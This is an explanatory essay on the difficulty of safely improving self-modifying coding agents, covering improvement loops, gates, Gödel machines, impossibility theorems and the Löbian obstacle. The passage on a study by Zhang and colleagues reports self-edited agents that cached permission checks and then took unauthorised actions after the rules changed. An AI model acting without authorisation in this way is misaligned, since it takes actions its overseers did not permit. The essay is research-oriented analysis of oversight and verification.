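# Why self-modifying software is hard to improve safely

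## How a program changes its own code, and what counts as an improvement

Self-modifying software changes its own code or instructions, and later runs use the changed version. Programmers have written it since the early computers, mostly for narrow purposes. Much current research concerns coding agents, which connect a large language model (a neural network that produces text and program code) to tools that read files, edit them and run commands. A coding agent can carry out programming tasks without a person directing each step. Its tools are themselves files of code, so an agent that can repair other people's programs can also edit itself. If the edit makes it a better programmer, its next edit may be better too.

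### An agent that rewrites its own editing tool

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent that could open files, run shell commands and do simple arithmetic, but could change a file only by writing the whole file out again. To alter one line in a thousand, the language model had to reproduce the other 999, which is slow, costs money for every word and gives the model many chances to change something by accident. The researchers then told the agent to find and implement an improvement to its own source code. Its first change was a "smart" editor, a tool that picks an editing method to suit the edit. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000 in model fees, the agent's success rate rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes the same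 weakness in another agent, which proposed replacing whole-file overwriting with edits to single lines.

The language models stayed frozen throughout, while the *agent code* changed. This is the ordinary program (tools, prompts, workflow) around the model, which many researchers call the scaffold or harness. Changing the agent code rather than the model is the usual arrangement. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 108 methods and found only 14 that mainly target the model itself. The survey counts an agent as changed only if it keeps something that alters how it handles later tasks, so repairing a user's program is not self-modification, however good the repair.

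Self-modification in this sense has little in common with older code that overwrote its own instructions. Many early computers had no hardware for stepping through a list of memory addresses, so a loop that added up a column of numbers would overwrite the address inside its own "add" instruction on each pass. The programmer had worked out every such change beforehand. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes later uses, such as hiding a program's workings from people who want to copy it or disguising a virus from detection software. These techniques change how the code looks but not the underlying algorithm, so there is little reason to ask whether the new version is better. That question is central for a coding agent, because a language model has just composed the change and the change is meant to make the program behave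 differently.

### The loop

Most systems of this kind repeat one cycle:

```
archive = {first version}
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = pick a version from the archive
    child  = copy of parent
    run parent on the task "improve the code in child"    # propose
    start child in a sandbox                              # run
    score  = child's result on the test tasks             # score
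    if the gate accepts child: add it to the archive      # keep
    otherwise: delete child                               # discard
```

The *parent* is the version that the loop modifies, and the *child* is the version that results. A *mutation* is any change that turns one into the other, whether it is random or written by a language model for a reason. The child runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without access to the systems it could damage. An *evaluator* produces the child's *score* there, and may be a set of tests, a benchmark or a second language model acting as judge. The *gate* is the rule that accepts or rejects the change, and a *false acceptance* occurs when it accepts a change that does not help or does harm. The *archive* stores earlier versions, and the search picks the next parent from them.

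Designs filter at different points. The system that Robeyns and colleagues built adds every child to its archive, including failures, and filters by always choosing the best scorer so far as the next parent. Task success counts for half of the score, and low cost and short running time count for a quarter each. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed the task score from the loop. Their system, ELITE, makes seven children from one parent, has the language model read the results, and combines compatible parts into a further child. Its gate checks only that this child compiles, starts and uses its tools in the right format.

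### Viable, higher-scoring, better

Let J(v) stand for the *true quality* of version v: how well it does at everything its users care about, whether or not anybody measures it. A child q improves on its parent p if

J(q) > J(p).

Zhou and colleagues give a form of this that one could in principle estimate. Let D be the range of tasks for which people will use the agent, and s(v, x) the performance of version v on task x within a fixed budget. The gain is then the average difference over all those tasks:

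J(q) − J(p) = E<sub>x∼D</sub>[s(q, x) − s(p, x)].

Nobody can compute this exactly. D includes tasks that no one has posed yet, and s would have to account for everything users care about, from wrong answers to wasted money, and weigh these things against each other. Yampolskiy points out that a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to call a new version of general-purpose software an improvement. A score avoids this difficulty by replacing D with a short list of tasks and s with whatever the evaluator can detect.

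Three claims about a child are therefore easy to confuse: that it is *viable*, meaning that it still runs and can still edit code; that it scores higher than its parent; and that J(q) > J(p). Even viability is far from certain. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports a run in which 49% of an agent's attempts to edit itself on SWE-bench yielded a working agent.

One of the children that Ren and colleagues examined fixed one fault in its parent's editing tool but introduced another. The parent's tool replaced a passage only if the file contained exactly the text that the model specified, so a stray space at the end of a line made the edit fail. The child fixed this by replacing the most similar passage when there was no exact match. But when the researchers asked the child's tool to replace a setting named `timeout_s` in a file that had no such setting, it replaced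 `timeout_ms` instead, whereas the parent's tool had correctly rejected the edit.

The child is viable, since its editor runs and edits files. Whether it scores higher than its parent depends on what the test contains. The researchers do not give a benchmark score for the child, so the numbers here are hypothetical. In a test of 100 edits, ten have stray spaces and none names a missing setting, so the parent gets 90 right and the child gets all 100. In daily use, ten edits in 100 also have stray spaces, but one names a missing setting. The parent refuses all 11 of these edits, and each refusal takes a minute because the model receives the error and tries again. The child silently changes the wrong setting once, and someone spends two hours finding the mistake. Per 100 edits, the parent wastes 11 minutes and the child 120, so the child is worse despite its perfect test score.

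A lower benchmark score doesn't always mean a worse agent. After Robeyns and colleagues' agent gained its first "smart" editor, its score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 on a file-editing benchmark but fell from 0.17 to 0.14 on SWE-bench Verified. With 50 tasks, chance alone moves a success rate of that size by about five percentage points, so the drop is no evidence that the agent got worse. A child that served its users well but had lost the ability to edit code might also be better than its parent without being viable.

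To check whether a higher score means anything, developers keep back a *held-out test*, a set of tasks that they don't use to write or select changes, and run it at the end. Ren and colleagues did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that generates variants of a coding agent and uses benchmark scores to choose among them. On the 60 tasks that guided the selection, its success rate rose from 60.0% to 86.7%. On two other benchmarks, it went from 64.0% to 63.3% and from 64.0% to 62.7%. Those drops are too small to count as losses, but none of the 27-point gain carried over. With a different language model inside the agent, there was a gain of six points on one of the two benchmarks and no gain on the other.

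### Two senses of "safely"

Improving a program safely can mean not breaking what already worked. The loose matching above is unsafe in this sense, because the parent handled the missing setting correctly and the child does not. Improving safely can also mean not introducing harmful behaviour, such as acting without permission. A change can introduce harmful behaviour even when every old function still works.

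*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks for permission before every protected action. To save time, an edit makes it store the answer and check again only when the version number of its access token changes. The edited program passes every test in less time. Later the service introduces delegated permission, which lets someone further up the chain of delegation withdraw the right to act without changing the token's version number. The edited program then carries on acting without authorisation, while the original would still behave correctly because it checks every time.

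The researchers ran this kind of test on 72 lines of descent, using three language models to edit the programs. All the programs had passed every initial test. After the rules changed, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited took unauthorised actions, while every unedited original remained correct. Programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had edited tended to fail in the other way, by not doing work that the rules allowed. Those that Qwen3 Coder had edited stayed correct. The two kinds of failure are therefore separate in practice as well as by definition, and a test for one may not detect the other.

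### Editing a copy and editing the running program

The loop above edits a copy, so if the child is broken, the parent remains and only the effort spent on the attempt is lost. Robeyns and colleagues enforce this separation with a supervising language model, instructed to step in at once if the agent tries out new tools on its own running code. The agent must start a fresh agent or write a test script instead. Ren and colleagues run each child in its own container, a sealed-off working environment, and remove the container afterwards.

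The alternative is to change the program in place while it runs. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an agent that reads its own functions from working memory and overwrites them there, without restarting or making a second copy. An error in the new code can end the whole process, so they made the agent stop the failed sequence of actions and pass the error message to the next step.

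Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, call the underlying problem fate-sharing: a faulty edit can disable both the agent and the logic it would need to diagnose and repair itself. Exo lets an agent revise its code in the middle of a task, but keeps a small part of the system out of the agent's reach. That part holds a record of past actions that the agent can add to but not erase, and a "guardian" that builds each new version and switches to it only if a check succeeds. By default, the check is only that the new version builds. This protects against a version that cannot start but does little about one that starts and works badly, and the researchers say their guarantees do not extend to better behaviour.

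Krentsel and colleagues report that Exo also runs in production, where it has handled roughly 10,000 tasks over about five million messages. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. Research has sped up, with 75 of the 108 methods in the survey by Zhou and colleagues dating from the first three quarters of 2026, though this figure counts papers rather than users. Among products, the same survey finds a preference for changes that people can inspect, such as stored notes, reusable skills and editable agent code. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its own code and prompts if several models review each change. Its human operator can always shut it down or restore an earlier version.

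### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that such software is hard to improve safely runs as follows.

1. No method tells in advance, for every change, whether it will help.
2. Most changes do not help.
3. Developers must therefore try changes and measure the results.
4. A measurement covers only what it measured.
5. The changed program makes the next change, so later versions inherit the errors that the gate accepted.

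If all five hold, even a well-run loop throws away most of its work, still keeps some bad changes, and then builds on them.

Premise 1 is about changes as a whole and still allows for good predictions about particular ones. For example, the danger in the loose-matching code is visible from reading it, and ELITE's language model limited the fallback to text that differs only in trailing spaces without running any benchmark tasks. Proof could also be used to judge a change. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial.

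The evidence on whether most changes fail is mixed. In ELITE's first successful round, six of the seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, against 60.0% for their parent, while the seventh scored 3.3%. This was a favourable case, because the parent could edit files only by overwriting them, which left easy improvements to make. The result suggests that the truth of premise 2 depends on how good the parent already is and on who or what writes the changes.

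ELITE also fits poorly with premise 3. Its loop never measured performance on tasks, yet its success rate rose from 60.0% to an average of 85.6% over three runs. The loop did need basic validity checks. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the average was 59.4%, slightly below the starting point. The loop also had no way to detect a drop in performance. When they scored each version from one run afterwards, they found that the success rate had fallen at two of the five accepted changes.

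Premise 4 is the least open to dispute, and the stored permission check shows the harm that can result. Premise 5 has some direct support. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often produced more poor ideas. Zhang and colleagues found that repairs succeeded more often when the editor started from the original program than when it started from the failed one, although the advantage varied with the language model. In their experiment a fixed model did all the editing, so a faulty program could pass on its code but could not make the editor worse. An agent that rewrites its own editing tool can pass on a worse editor as well as faulty code.

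## Proving before a change is made that it will help

A gate would not need to test changes if it accepted a change only after proving that it helps. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that works this way, and recent self-modifying agents are still named after it. The design challenges premise 1, that no method can determine in advance, for every change, whether it will help.

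### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run at the same time. A problem solver interacts with the outside world, and may do so poorly. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the whole program, including the proof searcher itself.

1. The program starts with axioms stored in its own code. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what rewards and costs actions bring, what the programmers assume about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. They also describe the program's own initial code and a utility function u, the quantity to maximise. Usually u is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
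2. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by copying in an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording part of the machine's current memory, so no invalid step can get in. They also write a candidate rewrite, a program called *switchprog*.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which has this form:

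   u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep the old code at time t).

4. If it is, and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and almost everything else.

Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own source code, and the same technique lets a program contain a full description of itself.

The proof only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, not calculate either side. Schmidhuber imagines an agent that finds its fridge empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should leave now without working out the best route. Small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the brief time the change takes.

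The main practical difficulty is how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among the proof-writing programs according to their probability, which falls steeply with their length. If a program with probability P needs f steps to write a proof, the searcher finds the proof after roughly f/P steps. In a language with 100 instructions, a given 20-instruction program has a probability of 100<sup>−20</sup>, so the search takes about 10<sup>40</sup> times as long as writing the proof. A rewrite could make the searcher faster, but the machine has to find that rewrite first. Schmidhuber left open which theorems to build in at the start so that the machine doesn't have to discover them.

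### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite such a machine carries out is "globally optimal", given consistent axioms and a utility function that can be stated formally. Here this means only that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another rewrite. Keeping the old code includes everything that code might go on to do, such as finding a better rewrite later. If that rewrite were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false, and the machine would not have proved it.

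This last step needs axioms that are true as well as consistent, because consistent assumptions can still be wrong about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that any proof about goals that concern the environment depends on assumed prior probabilities. Even an agent that computes correlations between its own actions and observations assumes that its memory is reliable.

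The stored permission check that Zhang and colleagues tested shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one axiom states that a permission changes only when the token's version number changes, which was true when the agent made its edit. A Gödel machine could then prove that storing the answer is safe and faster, so it would make the same edit. Delegated permission later makes the axiom false, but the machine could not learn this from the proof.

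The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a target theorem. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and answers that people without a proof "cannot do much either". The comparison is fair if people also rely only on proof, but developers can try an unproven change on a copy and measure the result.

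### Why no gate is right about every change

A gate might use some calculation other than a proof to work out whether each change helps. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the basic reason why this cannot always work. A computer can check whether a program contains the word "delete" by searching its text, but Rice's theorem covers questions about behaviour, such as whether the program ever outputs 1. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program and always finish, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

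Deciding whether a modified program (the child) behaves better than the original (the parent) can require settling an open mathematical problem. Suppose the parent does nothing useful, and the child searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and outputs 1 if it finds one. If outputting 1 counts as success, the child is an improvement exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false. A check that correctly accepted or rejected every child would have to settle that conjecture and every other question of the same form.

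*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a theorem about gates. Its measure of true quality is very simple. J(v) is 1 if program v, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate V takes a parent p and a child q and must always stop with a verdict. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. Theorem 1 states that no gate is both sound and complete.

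To prove it, they assumed that such a gate exists and built a child that defeats it. The parent p outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. The child is this program:

```
q, given the input 0:
    verdict = V(p, q)                  # run the gate on this very program
    if verdict is "accept": output 0
    if verdict is "reject": output 1
```

The child needs its own text in order to hand it to the gate. A result from the 1930s and 1940s, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that such a program exists. Since the gate always stops, so does the child, which leaves two cases:

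- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The child is no better than its parent, so the gate has made a false acceptance.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. The child is better than its parent, so the gate has turned away an improvement.

The child is good if rejected and bad if accepted, so the gate is wrong either way.

Beyond this crude measure, the same construction works for any measure of quality that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one possible behaviour above another, such as the success rate over a range of tasks. "Output 0" becomes "act like this bad program", and "output 1" becomes "act like this good one". Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a concrete child that makes the gate fail by consulting it.

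### Asking less of the gate

Theorem 2 also rules out a gate that doesn't judge every child but only picks one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. This holds even if the gate can read the code that generates the list. Moser and colleagues built a list whose first entry is a special child and whose other entries are all copies of the parent. The special child runs the selection procedure on the list, then outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if not. If the procedure picks the special child or a copy of the parent, it has picked a non-improvement. If it picks nothing, it has missed an improvement.

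A gate that tosses coins does no better. Proposition 1 covers a gate that accepts each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. If the gate stops after every sequence of tosses, there are only finitely many sequences. An ordinary program can therefore simulate them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which is impossible by Theorem 1.

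If time and the number of proposals are limited, a gate can run every candidate and correctly determine its time-limited score, but this is a lesser goal than determining J, which the gate still can't do correctly. The theorems don't cover gates that consult a person, so how well people would do remains an open question.

These results describe the worst case. Moser and colleagues stress that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for restricted kinds of change. The theorems also give no estimate of how often a gate will err on the changes a coding agent actually proposes. Schmidhuber had earlier made the related point that Rice's theorem covers functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. In principle, simulating that lifetime would settle any question about it. But a machine that has to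 learn by acting in the world would use up its lifetime trying out a single behaviour in full.

### What a gate that demands proof will miss

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that rejects everything never accepts falsely. A more useful one-sided design accepts a child only if a fixed checker verifies an accompanying proof that J(q) > J(p). Checking a finished proof always ends, and if the proof system yields only true statements, the gate never accepts falsely. The Gödel machine is the best-known design of this kind.

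Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts only changes it can prove helpful must miss infinitely many real improvements. For example, a child program that outputs 1 improves on every parent that never does, including parents that run forever. By trying every possible proof in order of length, a computer could list all the parents for which the gate would accept this child. Suppose that list were complete. To find out whether any program ever outputs 1, one could run it alongside the list and wait until it either outputs 1 or appears on the list. That would solve a version of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, so the list must be incomplete. It must also omit infinitely many parents, because a finite number could be added by hand to complete it.

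Missing infinitely many improvements may matter little, because most of them could be strange programs that nobody would write, but the argument doesn't show whether they are. Time limits a working machine more, since it can use only the proofs it finds in the time it has.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same proof system

A Gödel machine may replace its own proof searcher, and the new searcher will make further changes that the old one never examined. Schmidhuber's safeguard is that the machine must prove the first change useful with all the later changes it leads to taken into account. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why this is a demanding condition. For any standard proof system S that includes arithmetic, and any statement φ:

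if S proves "if S proves φ, then φ is true", then S proves φ.

S can prove "if S proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. It therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything.

Suppose a parent program acts only when it has a proof in the formal system S that the action will not lose any user's files, and it is to build a child program that follows the same rule. The parent can prove that the child will take an action b only if S proves that b loses no files. To conclude that the child is safe, the parent must infer from the existence of such a proof that b loses no files. By Löb's theorem, it can make this inference only for actions that it can already prove safe itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

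The parent could avoid this problem by checking each of the child's future actions separately, but then there would be little point in building a more capable child. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argue in *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. The parent therefore has to reason about the child's actions in general terms. The Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its makers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win.

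The simplest solution is to give the child program a weaker proof system than its parent's. The parent's system can include the assumption that everything the child's system proves is true, because that is a statement about a different system. But the child then needs a still weaker system for its own child. If the first program's system is built by adding ten such assumptions one after another, they run out after ten generations.

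Limiting the length of proofs does not easily avoid the problem. In 2019 the mathematician Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses. A parent could in principle inspect every possible proof up to a fixed length, but the number of such proofs grows exponentially with that length.

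Other remedies change what it means to trust a proof. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* separates the logic that the child uses from the parent's belief that this logic is sound. A critic objected that the parent can then trust a child that uses the logic, but not one that also shares the belief, so it cannot trust a copy of itself. The reply was that the parent can trust the child's actions even if the child lacks the belief. This works for one generation, but a child without the belief has no comparable grounds for trusting its own child.

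*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief until Löb's theorem no longer follows. Its agents never hold contradictory beliefs, but they do not always know whether they know something. The drawback is that these beliefs are no longer just the theorems of a standard proof system, because provability in such a system satisfies the conditions for Löb's theorem.

Much of the remaining work replaces proof with probability. Abram Demski describes two attempts in *Seeking Collaborators*, a request from about 2024 for help with this research. Reflective oracles let an agent look up the output of any computation, including its own, which no feasible computer can do. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, but Demski calls the result so far limited. In the discussion below the proposal, Demski reports losing interest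 in the approach through Löb's theorem because the probabilistic results seem strong enough.

Such proofs still rest on strong assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines a theorem by Demski and two colleagues, which assumes that an agent knows what its future self will choose. Any error in that knowledge carries over in full to the guarantee. The question was still open in 2026, when Demski was studying when one logical inductor should trust another, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS.

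The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop today's coding agents, because they don't base their changes on proofs. It also matters much less if the proof checker stays fixed and outside the program's control. Every later version then submits its changes to the same checker, and people, rather than the program, have to trust that the checker is sound.

### Changes that people and programs can prove correct

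Proofs are feasible for many particular changes. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, proved that it preserves the behaviour of every program it can compile, including those it rewrites to run faster. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, in which a computer accepts a program from a stranger only if it comes with a proof that it obeys a fixed safety rule, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The stranger does the hard work of finding the proof, and the computer only has to check it.

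*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the same division of labour to self-modification. A person, a search procedure or a language model may propose a change together with its proof, and only a small checker needs to be trustworthy. The example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and those programs may change the interpreter's rule for applying a function to its inputs. A change is accepted only with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, that it is a *conservative extension*, meaning that whatever worked in the original interpreter still gives the same results.

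One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that `(2 3 4)` multiplies the three numbers and gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof exists that old programs would be unaffected. The gate itself can be modified, but only with the approval of another gate one level up.

The proof guarantees that a change breaks nothing that worked, but not that the change is an improvement. For example, the Lean proof doesn't show whether anyone wants numbers to act as multiplication. CompCert's optimisations come closer to provable improvement because compilers have an unusually clear aim, which is to make programs run faster without changing their behaviour. Even there, the proof covers only the behaviour, and developers still have to measure the speed.

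*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes mathematical proofs in Lean and rewrites its own tools and workflow. A fixed program that the agent cannot edit runs Lean on every proof, so a false claim of success doesn't count. Lean could certify each solution but not whether a new workflow was better than the old one, so Li and colleagues relied on scores to judge that. Over 15 generations, the share of 244 held-out problems that the agent solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%, but the rise was not steady. One selected agent solved 38.9% in generation 2, and another solved only 11.9% in generation 9, slightly below the starting point.

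### A shortage of proofs or of exact statements

Until recently, the scarcity of proofs was reason enough to set the Gödel machine aside, but Amin argues that language models can now propose changes to a program along with the proofs that a gate requires. In mathematics, Li and colleagues report that Goedel-Architect, whose proof workflow people designed by hand, solves 99.2% of the miniF2F test problems, while their own agent reached 45.1% on the same benchmark. Results like this suggest that Schmidhuber's blind search through small programs is the wrong way to build a proof searcher.

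But each of those problems was stated exactly in Lean before any system tried to prove it. There is no comparable statement of what makes a coding agent better. A proof that J(q) > J(p) would need axioms about future tasks, the users and the output of the language model inside the agent.

It is especially hard to prove things about the language model. Its weights are an exact mathematical object, so one can reason about them in principle. But according to *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, one attempt at compact proofs about such networks took a lot of resources even for a toy problem in a toy model, and anything similar for a leading model would take too many. An agent's new editing tool helps only if the model uses it well, so a proof about the tool alone can't show that adding it will help.

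A proof can still establish useful facts about the tool. The loose-matching editor that replaced `timeout_ms` when asked to replace `timeout_s` would fail this specification: "Change the file only if it contains the requested text in exactly one place, ignoring spaces at the ends of lines." A language model could plausibly write an editor that meets the specification, along with a proof that it does. The proof would rule out that fault for every possible file, which no number of test files could do. It would not show that the agent repairs more bugs, and someone would first have to think of the specification.

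Self-modification makes such proofs harder, because a change often alters what the program is supposed to do. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* contrasts this with mathematics, where repairing a broken proof must leave the theorem unchanged. Many changes to ordinary software, such as adding a side effect or returning results in a new format, also alter its specification. A self-modifying agent would then have to write both the new specification and the code that meets it. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes a corresponding failure in mathematics, where a language model sometimes rewrites a problem into one that is easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer while people check the question, and suspects that people cannot delegate deciding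 what to ask.

A theoretical result supports the idea that specifications are the harder part to automate. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) considers a learner that must work out a teacher's rule from examples. In one case, the learner knows that the rule picks some of the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether their sum is odd (1) or even (0). It asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. These answers fit both "use the last two digits" and "use only the third digit from the end", but the two rules give different answers for the number 1. If the learner had asked about 1, 2 and 4 instead, the answers would have determined the rule for every number.

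So a few well-chosen tests can amount to a proof if the learner has an exact description of the possible rules. Lu proves that no general procedure can supply the right set of tests for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates and both always give an answer. A search will eventually find an input that separates the two candidates if they differ, but if they behave identically, the search never ends and the learner can never be sure that it should stop. Like Theorem 1, this is a worst-case result, and people regularly write good specifications for particular programs.

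Later systems named after the Gödel machine do not require proof that a change will be an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof with a benchmark score. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tried to approximate the optimal self-improving machine by running coding agents on software tasks. The original design also made limited use of observation. It let the machine record what it observed in its own memory as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

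## Predicting without proof which changes will help

A developer can estimate how likely a change is to help without being able to prove that it will. Software teams do this whenever they decide what to build next, and a language model can do it by reading a proposed edit. The theorems about gates don't rule this out, because a forecast can be useful without being right about every change. Its value depends on how often it is right and how much time and computation it takes compared with running the change.

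### How often software teams choose changes that work

Companies that run large websites have good records of how well they predict which changes will help, because they test changes on their users. In a controlled online experiment, the site randomly shows each visitor either the old version or the new one. The team decides beforehand which metric the change should improve, such as purchases per visitor. The change succeeds if that metric improves by more than chance would explain.

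*Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009), by Ron Kohavi and colleagues, reports that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. Another third made no detectable difference, and the rest made the metric worse. Fewer ideas worked in products that teams had already spent years improving. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022), by Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, reports later success rates of about 15% at the search engine Bing, 10% at Netflix, Booking.com and Google Ads, and 8% for Airbnb's search.

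These figures cover only ideas that a team thought worth building, so unfiltered ideas would probably do worse. But the figures also count as failures any real gains that were too small for the experiment to detect.

A low success rate doesn't prove that teams rank ideas badly, since the ideas they turned down may have been even worse. But teams do miss good ideas. In 2012 a Bing employee proposed a different way of displaying ad headlines. It needed only a few days' work, but managers gave it a low priority and left it for more than six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12%, an increase worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

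### Forecasting which of two research ideas will win

A more direct test of ranking is to show someone two ideas and ask which will do better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of competing methods from AI research papers, with the results removed from the descriptions. The researchers trained the language model GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the winner 77% of the time. Papers usually report that their own new method won, but the model's accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea won.

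The score expected from chance depends on how one guesses. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if the model named the right idea both times. Tossing a coin for each question would score 25% on average, while guessing once per pair and keeping the same answer would score 50%. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52%, which they describe as no better than guessing, but that is true only if the guesser gives the same answer both times.

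The researchers also recruited 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs. A majority vote of five specialists was right for 48.9% of them, no better than chance. The trained system was right for 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, so it is weak evidence that the system beats experts. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system was right for 21, but a consistent guesser would do at least as well by luck about one time in twelve.

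Training on past results carries over only partly to new subjects. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a model much smaller than GPT-5 scored 77.1% on language-processing benchmarks after such training, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without it. On benchmarks from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, none of the trained versions reached 50%. Blind guessing would score 25%, because a prediction counts only if it is correct with the two ideas presented in either order.

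### Forecasting what an edit to a program will do

An agent that modifies itself has to judge code as well as ideas. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare 18,438 pairs of complete machine-learning programs. The more accurate of two models picked the better program 61.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It did poorly when asked to rank many programs at once, with a rank correlation of about 0.23 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is an uninformative one.

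Newer models predict better, at least on an easier test. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three language models proposed 288 changes to working programs for past machine-learning competitions. The researchers asked for half to raise the score and half to lower it while still looking reasonable. Five models then read each change, with its code, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the changes and the weakest model, Kimi K3, for 69%. Roughly 43% of the changes raised the score, so always answering "worse" would have been right about 57% of the time.

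The size of the effect was harder to predict. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results, though this share ranged from 39% on one competition to 94% on another. These figures probably overstate how well the models would predict in practice, because an agent normally has to choose among changes that are all meant to help. The models were no more optimistic about their own proposals than about those of other models, which is especially important for self-modification.

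In the same experiment, 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's changes meant to raise the score did so, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. All three had a higher success rate than the website teams, but the starting programs were only average for the competitions, which left plenty to improve.

Even a perfect forecaster would make errors, because repeating the same experiment gives different results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this unavoidable error by running 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each. They then had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results of the same run. The simplest forecast is that the score will not change. The best models have closed about half the gap between that forecast's error and the unavoidable error. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap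 by October 2030.

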